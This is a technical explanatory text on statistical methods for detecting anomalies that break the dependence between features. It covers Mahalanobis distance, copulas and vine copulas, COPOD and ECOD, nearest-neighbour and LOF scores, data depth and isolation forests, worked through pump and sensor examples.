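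But a covariance matrix with every correlation set to zero also scored 0.94. With so few samples, the gain came from avoiding bad estimates of the correlations, and the detector had learned little about how features depend on each other. Such a detector could not distinguish (2, 2) from (2, −2).

Newer methods correct the variance in each principal direction separately, instead of pulling all the variances towards their average by the same proportion. Farina and colleagues tried two of these methods on simulated galaxy surveys, and both gave more stable results than the plain estimate when samples were scarce. For one of the two kinds of data, however, both could make the measurements look more precise than they were, and the problem grew with the number of features. In a novelty detector, that error would probably cause false alarms.

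### The pseudo-inverse

When the covariance matrix has no inverse, some software uses the *pseudo-inverse* instead. This inverts the variance in each direction where it is positive and gives zero weight to directions in which the training data did not vary, so the detector ignores any deviation in those directions.

Using the pseudo-inverse can hide joint novelty. The two sensors always agreed in training, so their difference has no variance and the pseudo-inverse gives it no weight. The point (2, −2) therefore gets a D² of 0, while (2, 2) gets 4, which makes the point where the sensors disagree look more ordinary than the one where they agree.

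With few samples, most of the directions the pseudo-inverse ignores have no variance only because there is too little data. With sixty requests and 768 features, it ignores at least 709 directions. Hartlap and colleagues strongly discourage using the pseudo-inverse when there are too few samples, because its error depends on the unknown true covariance and so has no simple correction. Fortuna, an open-source library for estimating the uncertainty of models, still applies it by default, and its developers describe it in a code comment as a reasonable approach. They correctly note that the result is the same if the matrix has an inverse. If it doesn't, adding a ridge term is safer, because deviations in directions without variance then count heavily.

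### Contaminated training data

The training data may contain faults. A few bad states can enlarge the estimated variances so much that these states and later faults of the same kind look ordinary, an effect called *masking*. scikit-learn's *Robust covariance estimation and Mahalanobis distances relevance* gives an example with 125 points, 25 of which are outliers with a large spread in the second feature. The true variance of that feature is 1, but the usual estimate is 7.5.

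The *minimum covariance determinant* method (MCD) searches for the subset of slightly more than half the points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. These points form the most compact ellipsoid. MCD estimates the mean and covariance from this subset, then rescales the result because a compact half of the data varies less than the whole. In scikit-learn's example the estimate is 1.2. MCD can tolerate up to (n − d − 1)/2 outliers, or 61 of the 125 points.

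MCD needs more data in return. In *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails*, Cerioli, Perrotta and Torti (2026) simulated heavy-tailed data without outliers. With 50 points and five features, the limit on the squared distance had to be about 1.5 times its large-sample value. MCD also did badly in high dimensions in the simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues. Fresh points were even further from the fitted model than with the ordinary estimate, including with more than five samples per feature, which many users consider safe.

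MCD can also discard rare but legitimate states. If a machine spends 5% of its time starting up, MCD may treat start-up as contamination, and the detector will then raise an alarm at every start.

### One ellipsoid for all the data

More data cannot help if the training states do not form an ellipsoid. Suppose a pump runs at idle or at full load but never in between. The mean of its training states is halfway between the two modes, so a pump stuck at half load has a D² of 0, lower than any ordinary state. *Kernel Outlier Detection* (2025) shows the same failure in a related score, which also takes the largest deviation over all linear directions but uses medians. In its example, a cluster of outliers in the interior of the data gets much lower scores than the regular points.

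If engineers know the modes, they can compute a mean for each and use the distance to the nearest mean. They must then decide whether the modes share a covariance matrix. With ten modes and 50 features, a shared matrix requires estimating 1,275 distinct entries, while separate matrices require estimating 12,750 from the same data.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) propose a compromise between shared and separate covariance matrices in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*. Each cluster has its own matrix, but a prior distribution pulls it towards the average of all clusters, and the data determine how strongly. In simulations with two features and ten clusters of 20 points, this method outperformed a shared matrix when the clusters differed in shape. Fully separate estimates did well only when each cluster had enough points.

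With hundreds of features, even the compromise overfitted. On image features, its detection performance stopped improving beyond about 128 dimensions. Simpler versions did better there on the harder cases. They rotated the features to the principal directions of the average covariance and let only the variances along those directions differ between clusters. They therefore modelled the dependence shared by all clusters but not the dependence specific to each one.

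Mahalanobis distance is harder to correct when the data follow a curve. Let x have a standard normal distribution and let y always equal x². The correlation between x and y is zero, because y rises equally as x moves away from zero in either direction. The mean of the data is (0, 1), so the state (0, 1) has a D² of 0, even though y is always 0 when x is 0. The ordinary state (2, 4) has a D² of 8.5, which is close to the alarm threshold.

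Adding x² as a third feature would expose the violation, since y − x² never varied in training, but an engineer would have to know about the curve to think of adding it. *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (2024) automates the idea with *kernels*, functions that compare states as if they had very many extra features of this kind. Since these features far outnumber the training states, the covariance has no usable inverse, so the method depends on a regularisation term, which the user has to choose along with the kernel.

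## How copulas separate single features from their dependence

The Mahalanobis distance can be large because of an extreme value in one feature or a break in the usual relationship between features, and the distance alone does not show which. It also measures only linear relationships, so it fails on data that follow a curve. A *copula* describes dependence of any shape between features, separately from their individual values.

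A copula is the joint distribution of the features' ranks rather than their raw values. A value's rank is the share of training values that are no larger. In all ten training states of the pump, speed and pressure have equal ranks, but the suspected leak has a speed rank of 0.9 and a pressure rank of 0.2.

### Sklar's theorem

In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution consists of its marginal distributions and a copula. Let F be the probability that every feature is at or below a given value, and let F₁ to F_d be the same probabilities for single features. Then there is a copula C such that

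F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

If the features are continuous, only one copula fits their joint distribution, though several can fit for categories such as colour and shape. Conversely, any copula can be combined with any marginal distributions to form a valid joint distribution. For example, reversing the order of the values in the pump's pressure column changes the copula but not the marginal distributions.

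If the distribution has a density f, the theorem becomes a product:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d) × c(u₁, …, u_d)

Here u₁ to u_d are the ranks and c is the *copula density*. It equals 1 everywhere if the features are independent. Otherwise it is above 1 for combinations that are more common than independence would make them, and below 1 for rarer ones. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

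−log f = −(log f₁ + … + log f_d) − log c

A state's improbability therefore splits exactly into a marginal part and a copula part. A detector that scores features one at a time can use only the marginal part. If each feature's value is ordinary on its own, any novelty must be in the copula part.

Take two standard normal features with a correlation ρ of 0.9. They have a *Gaussian copula*, for which

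−log c = ½ log(1 − ρ²) + (ρ²(x² + y²) − 2ρxy) / (2(1 − ρ²))

For the two points from the discussion of the Mahalanobis distance, this gives:

| | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal part | 5.84 | 5.84 |
| Copula part | −2.73 | 35.17 |
| Total | 3.11 | 41.01 |

The marginal parts are identical at (2, 2) and (2, −2). At (2, 2), one high value makes the other more likely, so the density is 15 times what it would be if the features were independent, and the copula part is negative. At (2, −2), the density is lower than under independence by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵.

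For normal data, the copula part is (D² − x² − y²)/2 minus a constant, so the split rearranges what the Mahalanobis distance already contains. The advantage of the split is that the copula part depends only on ranks, so replacing a feature with its logarithm does not change it. For two features with this copula, the copula part is 35.17 when one is at its 97.7th percentile and the other at its 2.3rd, whatever their marginal distributions.

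Ranks also lose information, because every speed above the pump's training maximum has rank 1, whether it is 2,501 rpm or 25,000 rpm. The marginal part or a range check has to detect these speeds.

### Building a copula from pairs

Even with the theorem, the copula is hard to estimate when there are many features. With d features, c is a function of d variables, and the data needed to learn it without assuming its form grow very quickly with d. *Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation* (Nagler and Czado, 2015) cites an example in which more than a million observations are needed with ten features to match the accuracy of 50 observations with one.

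A *vine copula* replaces the large problem with many small ones. Suppose an engineer records the pump's pressure (1), speed (2) and power consumption (3). The engineer first fits a two-feature copula, or *pair copula*, to pressure and speed, and another to speed and power. These show how pressure and power each depend on speed, but not whether pressure and power are related in any other way.

To find that out, the engineer uses the fitted pair copulas to compute conditional ranks. These give the position of each pressure among states with the same speed, and likewise for power. With the Gaussian copula above, a value of 2 has a rank of 0.98 overall but only 0.68 among states where the other feature is also 2. If the other feature is −2, the rank is almost exactly 1. The engineer then fits a third pair copula to the conditional ranks of pressure and power. The full copula density is the product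 of the three:

c = c₁₂(u₁, u₂) × c₂₃(u₂, u₃) × c₁₃|₂(u₁|₂, u₃|₂)

More features require more levels, which statisticians call *trees*. The first tree links the d features with d − 1 pair copulas. Each later tree links pairs from the previous tree, uses the conditional ranks from that tree, and has one fewer pair copula. The total is d(d − 1)/2, one for every pair of features, so five features need ten pair copulas.

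The engineer must choose which features to link. Vatter and Nagler (2025), in *Throwing Vines at the Wall*, give a formula for the number of possible vines, which comes to 480 for five features and about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ for ten. The usual greedy method links the most strongly dependent features first and never revises a link. Vatter and Nagler instead generated vines at random and kept the one that best fitted held-out data. Their method consistently beat the greedy one on real datasets.

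A *D-vine* restricts the choice by arranging the features in a line. *Growing simplified vine copula trees* (2017) explains that their order fixes all higher trees. Five features can be ordered in 60 ways if a line and its reverse count as one. But each pair copula needs a family, a formula for its shape, such as the Gaussian or one that allows stronger dependence among high values than among low ones. With six families, the ten pair copulas allow about 60 million combinations for every order. The pair copulas also can't be fitted separately, because a poor choice in the first tree distorts the conditional ranks in all later trees.

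### What the simplification costs

Nearly all vines rely on a *simplifying assumption*, here that the pair copula for pressure and power is the same at every speed. Nagler and Czado prove that, under this assumption, the estimate converges at a rate that does not depend on the number of features. For a density with two continuous derivatives, halving the error of a general estimator with ten features takes at least 128 times as much data, compared with eight times as much at the two-feature rate. In their simulations, the vine did better than a general estimator once there were more than a few features, even when the assumption was badly wrong.

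Under the assumption, however, a vine can miss some joint novelty. Let u and v be independent ranks, and let w be the fractional part of u + v. Every pair of these variables is independent, but any two determine the third. A simplified vine fitted to such data has a copula density of 1 everywhere, so it accepts every combination of u, v and w, even impossible ones.

*Truncation* saves more computation in a similar way. *Bayesian model selection of vine copulas* (2026) describes it as picking a tree and treating all pair copulas above it as independence copulas. According to Vatter and Nagler, the computation per state then grows in proportion to d instead of d². A truncated vine misses any violation that first appears in the trees above the cut.

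### Tracing an anomaly to a pair of sensors

Because a vine's density is a product, the copula part of a state's improbability is a sum with one term per pair copula. *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas* (Pearson, Zanello and colleagues, July 2026) uses these terms to locate faults. The method fits all six families at each position by gradient descent and keeps up to four that a statistical test does not distinguish. It keeps up to eight partial vines as it moves from one tree to the next, then adjusts all parameters of the surviving vines together.

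For each new state, the method computes −log c for every pair copula and compares it with the median for ordinary training states. The overall score is the average of the few largest deviations. This score leaves out the marginal part, so it measures only joint novelty.

They tested it on two datasets. Each state in *Wilt* is a segment of a satellite image with five spectral features, and the anomalies are diseased trees. The two classes overlap almost perfectly in plots of the original features. The other dataset has four months of hourly levels from four neighbouring sensors in an Italian sewerage network. At some point Sensor 4's readings stopped moving with those of the other three but stayed within their usual range, so a range check would not have flagged them.

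The method may give a state one label or, if it is uncertain, both:

| Data | True class | Test states | Correct label only | Wrong label only | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilt | Ordinary | 228 | 151 | 22 | 55 |
| Wilt | Anomalous | 77 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
| Sewerage | Ordinary | 256 | 191 | 21 | 44 |
| Sewerage | Anomalous | 335 | 273 | 32 | 30 |

The share of wrong labels is low partly because the thresholds were calibrated on labelled states so that at most about 10% of each class would be wrong. A worse score would mainly have produced more double labels, so the better measure is the share of anomalies with only the correct label, which is 87% for Wilt and 81% for the sewers. At the false alarm rate in the table, an operator who checks the sewers hourly would get about two false alarms a day.

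The sewerage scores pointed to the right sensor, Sensor 4. Both pair copulas that involve it in the first tree had high scores, as did the pair copula in the top tree. One high score would only have narrowed the fault to a pair of sensors, but two high-scoring pairs with a sensor in common suggest that this sensor is at fault. A sensor at the end of the line has only one neighbour in the first tree, so it would be harder to single out.

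These results do not show that a vine is necessary. Pearson and colleagues compared two versions of their own method but did not test the vine against a simpler joint measure, such as a Mahalanobis distance, which needs only ten covariance entries for four sensors. All the sewerage anomalies also came from one faulty sensor. The vines in the table were fitted with a penalty for giving known anomalies a high density, an advantage that a detector of unknown faults would lack. Without the penalty, the number of ordinary sewerage readings with only the correct label fell from 191 to 116, though on Wilt it rose from 151 to 179.

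### COPOD and ECOD

COPOD (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the best-known detector with "copula" in its name, does not use dependence between features. For each feature, it computes the share of training values at or below the new value (the left tail) and the share at or above it (the right tail), then takes the negative logarithm of each share. It sums the results over all features in three ways: using every left tail, using every right tail, and using each feature's longer tail, judged by its skewness. The score is the largest of the three sums.

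The algorithm never examines two features together. Its derivation starts from an empirical copula, the share of training states that are at or below the new state on every feature. It then replaces this joint share with a product of single-feature shares, "multiplying all uj's together", which is correct only if the features are independent. With a correlation of 0.9, both features are at or above 2 in about 1.3% of states, but the product gives 0.05%.

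In the pump example, the leak scores 1.7. Eight of the ten training states score higher, and states 1 and 10 score highest, at 4.6, because they have the most extreme single values. For two normally distributed features whose samples both happen to be slightly skewed to the right, (2, 2) scores 7.57 and (2, −2) scores 3.81, although (2, −2) should score higher.

Keeping the joint share would not have fixed this. Almost every state with y at or below −2 also has x at or below 2, so the left-tail share of (2, −2) is an unremarkable 2.3%. The rare event is a high x together with a low y, which has a probability of about 4 in 10²¹. A detector that used tail shares to find such events would have to check every combination of high and low tails, and d features have 2^d such combinations. The copula density avoids this problem because it measures how common states are near the point.

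ECOD uses the same formula, but its name is more accurate because it refers to the cumulative distribution of each feature. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write in *ECOD* that "we compute its tail probability across all dimensions via an independence assumption". The two papers also report the same average accuracies on 30 datasets, up to rounding, for the full method and each of its variants.

Most people run the versions in PyOD, an open-source library of outlier detectors, which differ slightly from the published formula. In Li and Zhao's *Source code for pyod.models.copod*, COPOD uses either the skewness-based tail score or the average of both tails for each feature, then adds up the results. PyOD's ECOD takes the larger tail score for each feature before adding, so (2, 2) and (2, −2) usually tie. In every version, shuffling each column of the training data separately would destroy all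 dependence between features without changing any new state's score. Researchers also remove the copula this way to create test anomalies, which leaves no change in the single features for a detector of this kind to find.

Li and colleagues make the assumption partly because a joint cumulative distribution takes more data to estimate as features are added, whereas their method needs only single-feature distributions. On a laptop, ECOD processed a million states with 10,000 features in about 90 minutes. They also argue that an outlier is unlikely to resemble normal points on every feature, and both methods ranked well in their own comparisons. But ECOD did worse where outliers were in the middle of the normal range. They left relationships between features to future work, suggesting vine copulas as one option.

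The name COPOD still misleads people into thinking that the method models dependencies between features. *EngineAD* (Hojjati, Roth and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine detectors on sensor data from 25 trucks, described it that way and contrasted it with a histogram method that assumes independence. Yet the F1-scores of the two methods never differed by more than 0.02 on any truck.

Hojjati and colleagues' detectors did receive some information about dependence, because their inputs were principal components, which are weighted sums of the sensor readings. A per-feature detector given x + y and x − y would flag (2, −2). But they kept only enough components to explain 95% of the variance, and a broken relationship between sensors may show up only in the components they dropped.

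### Splitting the data into simpler parts

Another way to recover dependence is to divide the training data into groups and use a per-feature detector for each group. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) does this with *Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*. These networks learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results, whereas an ordinary neural network applies fixed functions to weighted sums of its inputs. Each learned curve consists of short pieces, and a training example changes only the pieces near its own value.

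The detector compares a trained network with an untrained copy. If their curves differ at a new state's values, the training data must have covered those values. If the curves are nearly the same, the values are unfamiliar. The score is the median difference over all curves.

Canevaro and colleagues write that the detector captures marginal distributions well but is limited in modelling the joint distribution, because each curve has one input. They show this with training points in the shape of an L, where the basic detector fails. They then divide the points into two groups with *k-means*, an algorithm that groups nearby points, and train a network on each group. A new state counts as familiar if at least one network recognises it. This works because an L consists of two rectangles. For data with class labels, they make one group per class.

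In general, partitioning recovers the joint distribution if the features are independent within each group, even if they depend on each other overall.

In the pump example, suppose the training data is split into states 1 to 5 and states 6 to 10, and each group has its own range check. The suspected leak now fails both checks, because its speed belongs to the second group and its pressure to the first. But a smaller leak, with 4.2 bar at 2,450 rpm instead of the usual 5.8 bar, passes the second group's check. This happens because speed and pressure still rise together within each group, and range checks don't account for that.

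Dividing the data into more groups makes the range checks tighter. If two features lie along a straight diagonal band, the ranges of two equal groups cover half of the original box, and those of ten groups cover a tenth. But if the data vary freely in five directions, ten divisions in each direction make 100,000 groups. Each group also has less data. If an engineer divides 1,000 states equally into 50 groups, each range comes from 20 states, and an ordinary new value falls outside its group's range 9.5% of the time for each feature.

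Canevaro and colleagues report better average results than earlier detectors on seven benchmarks of images and hospital records. These results do not establish how well partitioning recovers dependence. In one hospital test, for example, they created the anomalies by multiplying a single feature by a constant, and a per-feature detector can often catch such anomalies without partitioning.

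## Nearest neighbours and data depth

Nearest-neighbour methods compare a new state only with the few training states most like it, which is a more local comparison than dividing the training data into groups. They assume no shape for the data, so they can handle curves and separate clusters.

The simplest score is the distance from the new state to its k-th nearest training state. Choosing a k above 1 guards against a single faulty reading in the training data. A new fault may be close to that reading, but its second or third nearest neighbour will still be far away.

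### A pump with two modes

Suppose the pump that runs only at idle or at full load has eight training states, measured in rescaled units. The four idle states are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square. The four full-load states form the same square shifted 10 units along both axes, from (10, 10) to (11, 11).

A pump stuck at half load is at the mean, (5.5, 5.5), so its Mahalanobis distance is 0. But its second nearest training state is 6.4 away, while every training state has its second nearest neighbour at a distance of 1. The half-load state is therefore by far the most unusual by nearest-neighbour distance with k = 2.

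With k = 4, the result reverses. Each training state has only three others in its cluster, so its fourth neighbour is in the other cluster, at least 12.7 away. The half-load state's fourth neighbour is only 7.1 away, so that state now looks more ordinary than any training state. So k must be smaller than the smallest group of legitimate states, whose size the engineer may not know.

### Local outlier factor

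One distance limit may not suit every cluster. Suppose the idle readings are 0.1 apart, a tenth of their earlier spacing. A state half a unit from the idle cluster is then clearly unusual, but its second-neighbour distance of 0.51 is only half that of an ordinary full-load state.

The *local outlier factor* (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing a state's density with that of its neighbours. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, give the steps. For a state p and each of its k nearest neighbours o, take the *reachability distance*

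reach(p, o) = max{distance from o to its own k-th neighbour, distance from p to o}

The local density of p is 1 divided by the average of these distances. The LOF is the average density of p's neighbours divided by the density of p. A value near 1 means p is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger value marks an outlier.

With k = 2, the state near the tight idle cluster has an LOF of about 5, and every training state has an LOF of 1. In the original example with equal spacing, the half-load state has a density of 1/6.4 and its neighbours have a density of 1, so its LOF is 6.4.

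### Computing cost

A nearest-neighbour detector must store the whole training set. Without an index, checking one new state against a million training states with 50 features takes 50 million subtractions and multiplications, which a modern processor does in a fraction of a second. Scoring the training states against each other, for example to set a threshold, requires computing about half a trillion distances. Indexes that skip most comparisons work well with few features but tend to fail beyond 10 or 20.

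### Scaling changes the neighbours

The neighbours also depend on the units. In the table of ten pump states, the suspected leak was at 2,350 rpm and 2.4 bar. If an engineer computes distances from the raw numbers, the leak's nearest training state is state 9, at a distance of 2.9, because the speeds are the same and the pressures differ by 2.9 bar. The training states' speeds differ from each other by at least 150 rpm, so each training state is at least 150 from its nearest neighbour, and the leak looks more familiar than any of them.

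If the engineer records pressure in pascals (100,000 to the bar), the nearest training state becomes state 2, which has the same pressure. The leak is 1,200 away from state 2, while the training states are at least 20,000 apart, so the leak still looks familiar. In both cases one feature dominates the distance, and the detector hardly uses the other. The leak stands out only after the engineer rescales both features to the range from 0 to 1, which puts it 0.54 from state 5.

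Rescaling each feature separately is not enough, because it gives useless sensors the same weight as useful ones. Measuring neighbour distances with the inverse covariance matrix removes the effect of units and gives more weight to deviations that break the usual correlations, but the engineer must then estimate the covariance.

### How much data a density estimate needs

If r is the distance from a state to its k-th nearest neighbour among n training states, the density near that state is roughly k/n divided by the volume of a ball of radius r. Ranking states by this distance therefore ranks them by estimated density. A *kernel density estimate* is smoother. It places a bump of width h on each training state and adds up the bumps.

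Wide bumps blur the density, which causes an error proportional to h² if the density has two continuous derivatives. Narrow bumps contain few states. About n·hᵈ states contribute at any point, so the random error is proportional to 1/√(n·hᵈ). The best width balances the two errors, and the total error then shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2/(d + 4))

Halving the error takes 2^((d + 4)/2) times as much data:

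| Features | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times |
| 5 | 23 times |
| 10 | 128 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times |
| 50 | 134 million times |

These rates apply if the data vary freely in every direction. The pump's states lie along a narrow band, so for neighbour distances they behave almost like data with one feature. A detector also needs only a density estimate good enough to rank novel states below ordinary ones, and a crude estimate can do that when the novel states are in empty space. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) reports simulations in which nearest-neighbour methods compared favourably with other leading detectors.

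### Distance concentration

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) raised a more basic objection in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* They proved that, under broad conditions, the distance to the nearest data point approaches the distance to the farthest as features are added. In their experiments, this could happen with as few as 10 to 15 features.

For example, if states have d independent, standard normal features, the distance between two states averages about √(2d), with a standard deviation near 1. Distances are therefore about 14 ± 1 for 100 features and about 141 ± 1 for 10,000. The theorem requires the spread of distances to shrink in this way relative to their mean. If one factor, such as speed, drives all the features, that condition fails and near states remain distinguishable from far ones.

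Zimek and colleagues replied that the main problem is irrelevant features, on which the state is ordinary, rather than concentration. A state that deviates on every feature becomes easier to detect as features are added. To show both effects, they drew 100,000 points with 100 features and planted an outlier two standard deviations from the mean on some features and random on the rest. They varied the number of features on which it deviated and recorded its LOF.

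The squared distance between two ordinary states with 100 normal features averages 200, with a standard deviation of 28. Each feature on which one state is two standard deviations out adds 3 to that average. If all 100 features deviate, the average rises by 300, more than ten standard deviations. If only two do, it rises by 6, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 28. *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for outliers in general: more dimensions help if the outlier deviates in a large fraction of them and hurt if it deviates in only a few.

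Joint novelty often involves only a few features. The leak's squared distance from its nearest training state is 0.54², or 0.29. Suppose the engineer adds 48 unrelated sensors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. They add an average of 8 to the squared distance between two states, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and this variation hides the leak. A detector that used only speed and pressure would still find it, but nobody knows in advance which of the 1,225 pairs to examine, and different faults involve different pairs.

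However, *The Curse Revisited* (2021) finds that neighbour relations can reflect the underlying truth even when noise dominates the distances.

### Three definitions of depth

*Data depth* measures how central a state is in the training data, again without an assumed distribution. Low depth suggests novelty.

*Halfspace depth*, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, is easiest to picture with two features. Draw a line through the new state and find the share of training states on one side of it, including any on the line. The depth is the smallest share that any line and either side can give. With more features, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line:

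HD(x) = min over directions u of the share of training states xᵢ with uᵀxᵢ ≤ uᵀx

*Simplicial depth*, which Regina Liu published in 1990, is the share of triangles formed by three training states that contain the new state, when there are two features. With d features, the shapes have d + 1 corners. The pump's ten states form 120 triangles and none contains the leak, so the leak's simplicial depth is 0. Its halfspace depth is also 0, because a line can separate it from all ten states.

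*Projection depth* starts from the *Stahel-Donoho outlyingness*, named after Werner Stahel and David Donoho:

O(x) = max over directions u of |uᵀx − median| / MAD

The median here is the median of the training states' projections uᵀxᵢ, and the MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of those projections from it. The depth is 1/(1 + O). The Mahalanobis distance instead uses the mean and standard deviation, which a single extreme value can distort. The median and MAD in any one direction stay bounded as long as fewer than half the training states are faulty.

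For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the point (2, −2) has an outlyingness of 13 and a depth of 0.07. For (2, 2) the values are 3.0 and 0.25.

*Anomaly detection using data depth* (Mozharovskyi and Valla, 2022) illustrates this advantage with a simulated production line that takes two measurements of each item. With 500 clean training items, separate limits on each measurement caught three of four anomalies, and a Mahalanobis limit caught all four. But when the training set had only 25 items and included the four anomalies, the Mahalanobis limit missed all four, while projection depth still flagged them.

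### What statisticians require of a depth

Zuo and Serfling (2000), in *General Notions of Statistical Depth Function*, list four desirable properties:

- Affine invariance: changing units, or replacing two features with their sum and difference, leaves the depth unchanged.
- Maximality at the centre: if the distribution has a natural centre, such as a point of symmetry, the depth is highest there.
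- Monotonicity: depth never rises as a state moves away from the deepest point along a straight line.
- Vanishing at infinity: depth approaches zero for states ever further away.

The first property solves the scaling problem, since the leak has the same depth whether the engineer records pressure in bar or pascals. But the second and third make depth unsuitable for data with several clusters, because they prevent depth from being lower in the gap between two clusters than in the clusters. In the two-mode example, the half-load state is the centre of symmetry. Its halfspace depth is 0.5, while the eight training states have depths between 0.125 and 0.375. Its projection depth is 1, the highest possible value.

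### Empty space outside the hull

Halfspace and simplicial depth are zero everywhere outside the convex hull of the training data, so a slightly unusual state outside it gets the same score as an impossible one. With many features, nearly all ordinary new states also fall outside the hull and get zero.

Castellanos and Mozharovskyi (2025), in *Data Depth as a Risk*, note that the error of an estimated halfspace depth shrinks in proportion to 1/√n however many features there are. This helps less than a comparison with the much slower rate for density estimates suggests, because the depths themselves become tiny as features are added. For 20 independent normal features, a typical state has a true depth of about 4 in a million, but an estimate from 1,000 training states can only be a multiple of 0.001.

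Projection depth stays positive outside the data's convex hull. Mozharovskyi and Valla compared it with halfspace depth on 90 ordinary points and a cluster of ten anomalies that broke the correlation between two features. The cluster's centre was 2.2 standard deviations from the ordinary mean on one feature and 0.9 on the other, so a range check at three standard deviations would not have flagged it. Projection depth separated all ten anomalies from the ordinary points, but halfspace depth did not.

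Exact projection depth needs at least twice as many training states as features. With d features, there is always a direction in which d training states have the same projection. If those are more than half of all the states, the MAD in that direction is zero and almost every new state has infinite outlyingness. The problem is worse if each state is a whole curve, such as a pressure trace. According to *Projection depth for functional data* (2025), a direct extension of depth to such data can be zero almost everywhere.

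### Searching for the worst direction

According to Mozharovskyi and Valla, the best exact algorithm for halfspace depth takes time proportional to n^(d − 1) log n. With 1,000 training states and ten features, that is roughly 10²⁷ steps or more, and simplicial depth would require checking about 2 × 10²⁵ shapes.

Software therefore approximates halfspace and projection depth by trying a limited number of directions. The smallest depth it finds is never below the true depth, so any error makes a state look more ordinary than it is. Random directions are also inefficient. With 50 uncorrelated features, the best of 5,000 random directions typically picks up only about half of a deviation.

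*Refined random search* keeps the best direction so far and samples again in a narrower cone around it. Leone, Mozharovskyi and Bounie (2025), in *Massive parallelization of projection-based depths*, ran it on a graphics processor up to 7,000 times faster than existing methods. With 10,000 training states, 150 features and 100,000 directions, computing a depth took about 0.3 seconds. An alarm depends only on whether the depth is below the threshold, and *seMCD* (2025) describes how to design the computation to answer that question.

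### Recent detectors

Projection depth has done well on at least one real dataset where anomalies are hard to detect from single features. In Mozharovskyi and Valla's tests, it found 54% of the diseased trees in the Wilt satellite data, compared with 39% for LOF and 2% for isolation forest, which splits the data on one feature at a time. These percentages may be too high. All seven methods scored exactly 100% on every dataset in which more than a third of the points were anomalies, which suggests a scoring error.

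Castellanos and Mozharovskyi adapted depth to data with several clusters. They showed that halfspace depth equals the lowest error, suitably weighted, that a linear classifier can achieve when separating the new state from the training data. They then replaced the linear classifier with a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. On simulated data with two clusters, the new depth was high at both centres and lower between them. Its AUROC averaged 0.87 on nine real datasets, against 0.78 for LOF, though LOF was better on four of them. The user has to choose the kernel width and a penalty that keeps the classifier from separating every state.

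*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) describes a detector that combines deviations in median and MAD over 1,024 random directions and also checks each feature separately. In simulations with 50 to 200 features, Diop planted anomalies that broke the correlations among three or six features but kept each feature's value nearly normal. The detector had an AUROC of 0.91, while ECOD, which scores each feature separately, was close to chance at 0.53. The directions in which a state deviates most also indicate which features are responsible.

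Diop's detector includes a correction for separate clusters, because a gap between two modes inflates the MAD and hides states inside the gap. In each direction, the detector also measures how far a state's projection is from those of its neighbours, so a lone half-load state would count as unusual. In tests on real data, the correction slightly lowered the average AUROC, from 0.750 to 0.745, but Diop kept it because it helped on some datasets with several modes.

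## Experiments with planted anomalies

Like Diop, other researchers have planted anomalies to test detectors, both in simulated data and in data modelled on real datasets.

### How an isolation forest scores a state

The *isolation forest*, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published in 2008, is among the most popular anomaly detectors. It relies on the idea that separating an unusual state from the rest takes far fewer random cuts than separating a typical one.

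A forest often has 100 trees, each built from its own random sample of training states, commonly 256. To build a tree, the algorithm picks a feature at random, then a random value between that feature's smallest and largest values in the sample. States below the value go into one branch and the rest into the other. The algorithm repeats this in each branch until a state is alone or the branch reaches a depth limit, which is eight cuts for 256 states.

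A new state follows the cuts down each tree, and the number of cuts on its way is its *path length*. If several training states remain where the path ends, the algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts still needed to separate them. With h as the average path length over all trees, the score is

s = 2^(−h/c(n))

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

where n is the sample size and H(k) is about ln k + 0.577. The constant c(n) is the typical path length in a random tree with n states, and it equals 10.2 for 256 states. A state with an average path of 10.2 cuts therefore scores 0.5, and one with an average path of 5 scores 0.71. Higher scores mean more anomalous states.

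### Ghost clusters at unseen pairings

In *Extended Isolation Forest*, Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) simulated data with two features, x and y, placing one cluster of points around (0, 10) and another around (10, 0). They trained an isolation forest on these points and mapped its scores over the whole plane.

The scores were correctly low at both clusters, but they were also low in bands that ran from each cluster parallel to the axes. Where the bands crossed, near (0, 0) and (10, 10), the map showed two "ghost" clusters, regions that looked normal but contained no data. Each ghost pairs values that appear separately in the data but never together. For the pump that runs only at idle or at full load, one ghost would be full-load speed with idle pressure, which is what a bad leak would look like.

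This is surprising at first, because a tree can represent joint structure. If the first cut is at x = 5, the left branch contains only the cluster around (0, 10), and a second cut in that branch at y = 5 would isolate the state (0, 0).

But the algorithm never makes that second cut, because it draws each cut value from the range of the training states in the branch, where y stays close to 10. Each cut on y leaves (0, 0) on the same side as the lowest training states, and cuts on x separate it no faster than a typical training state. So (0, 0) gets the same path length as a state at the lower edge of the cluster, and its distance below the cluster makes no difference. If the first cut is at y = 5 instead, (0, 0) joins the other cluster and the same thing happens with x and y exchanged.

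A cut at y = 5 can follow a cut on x only if the branch still contains states from both clusters, for example because the cut on x went through the edge of one of them. That is uncommon when the clusters are far apart.

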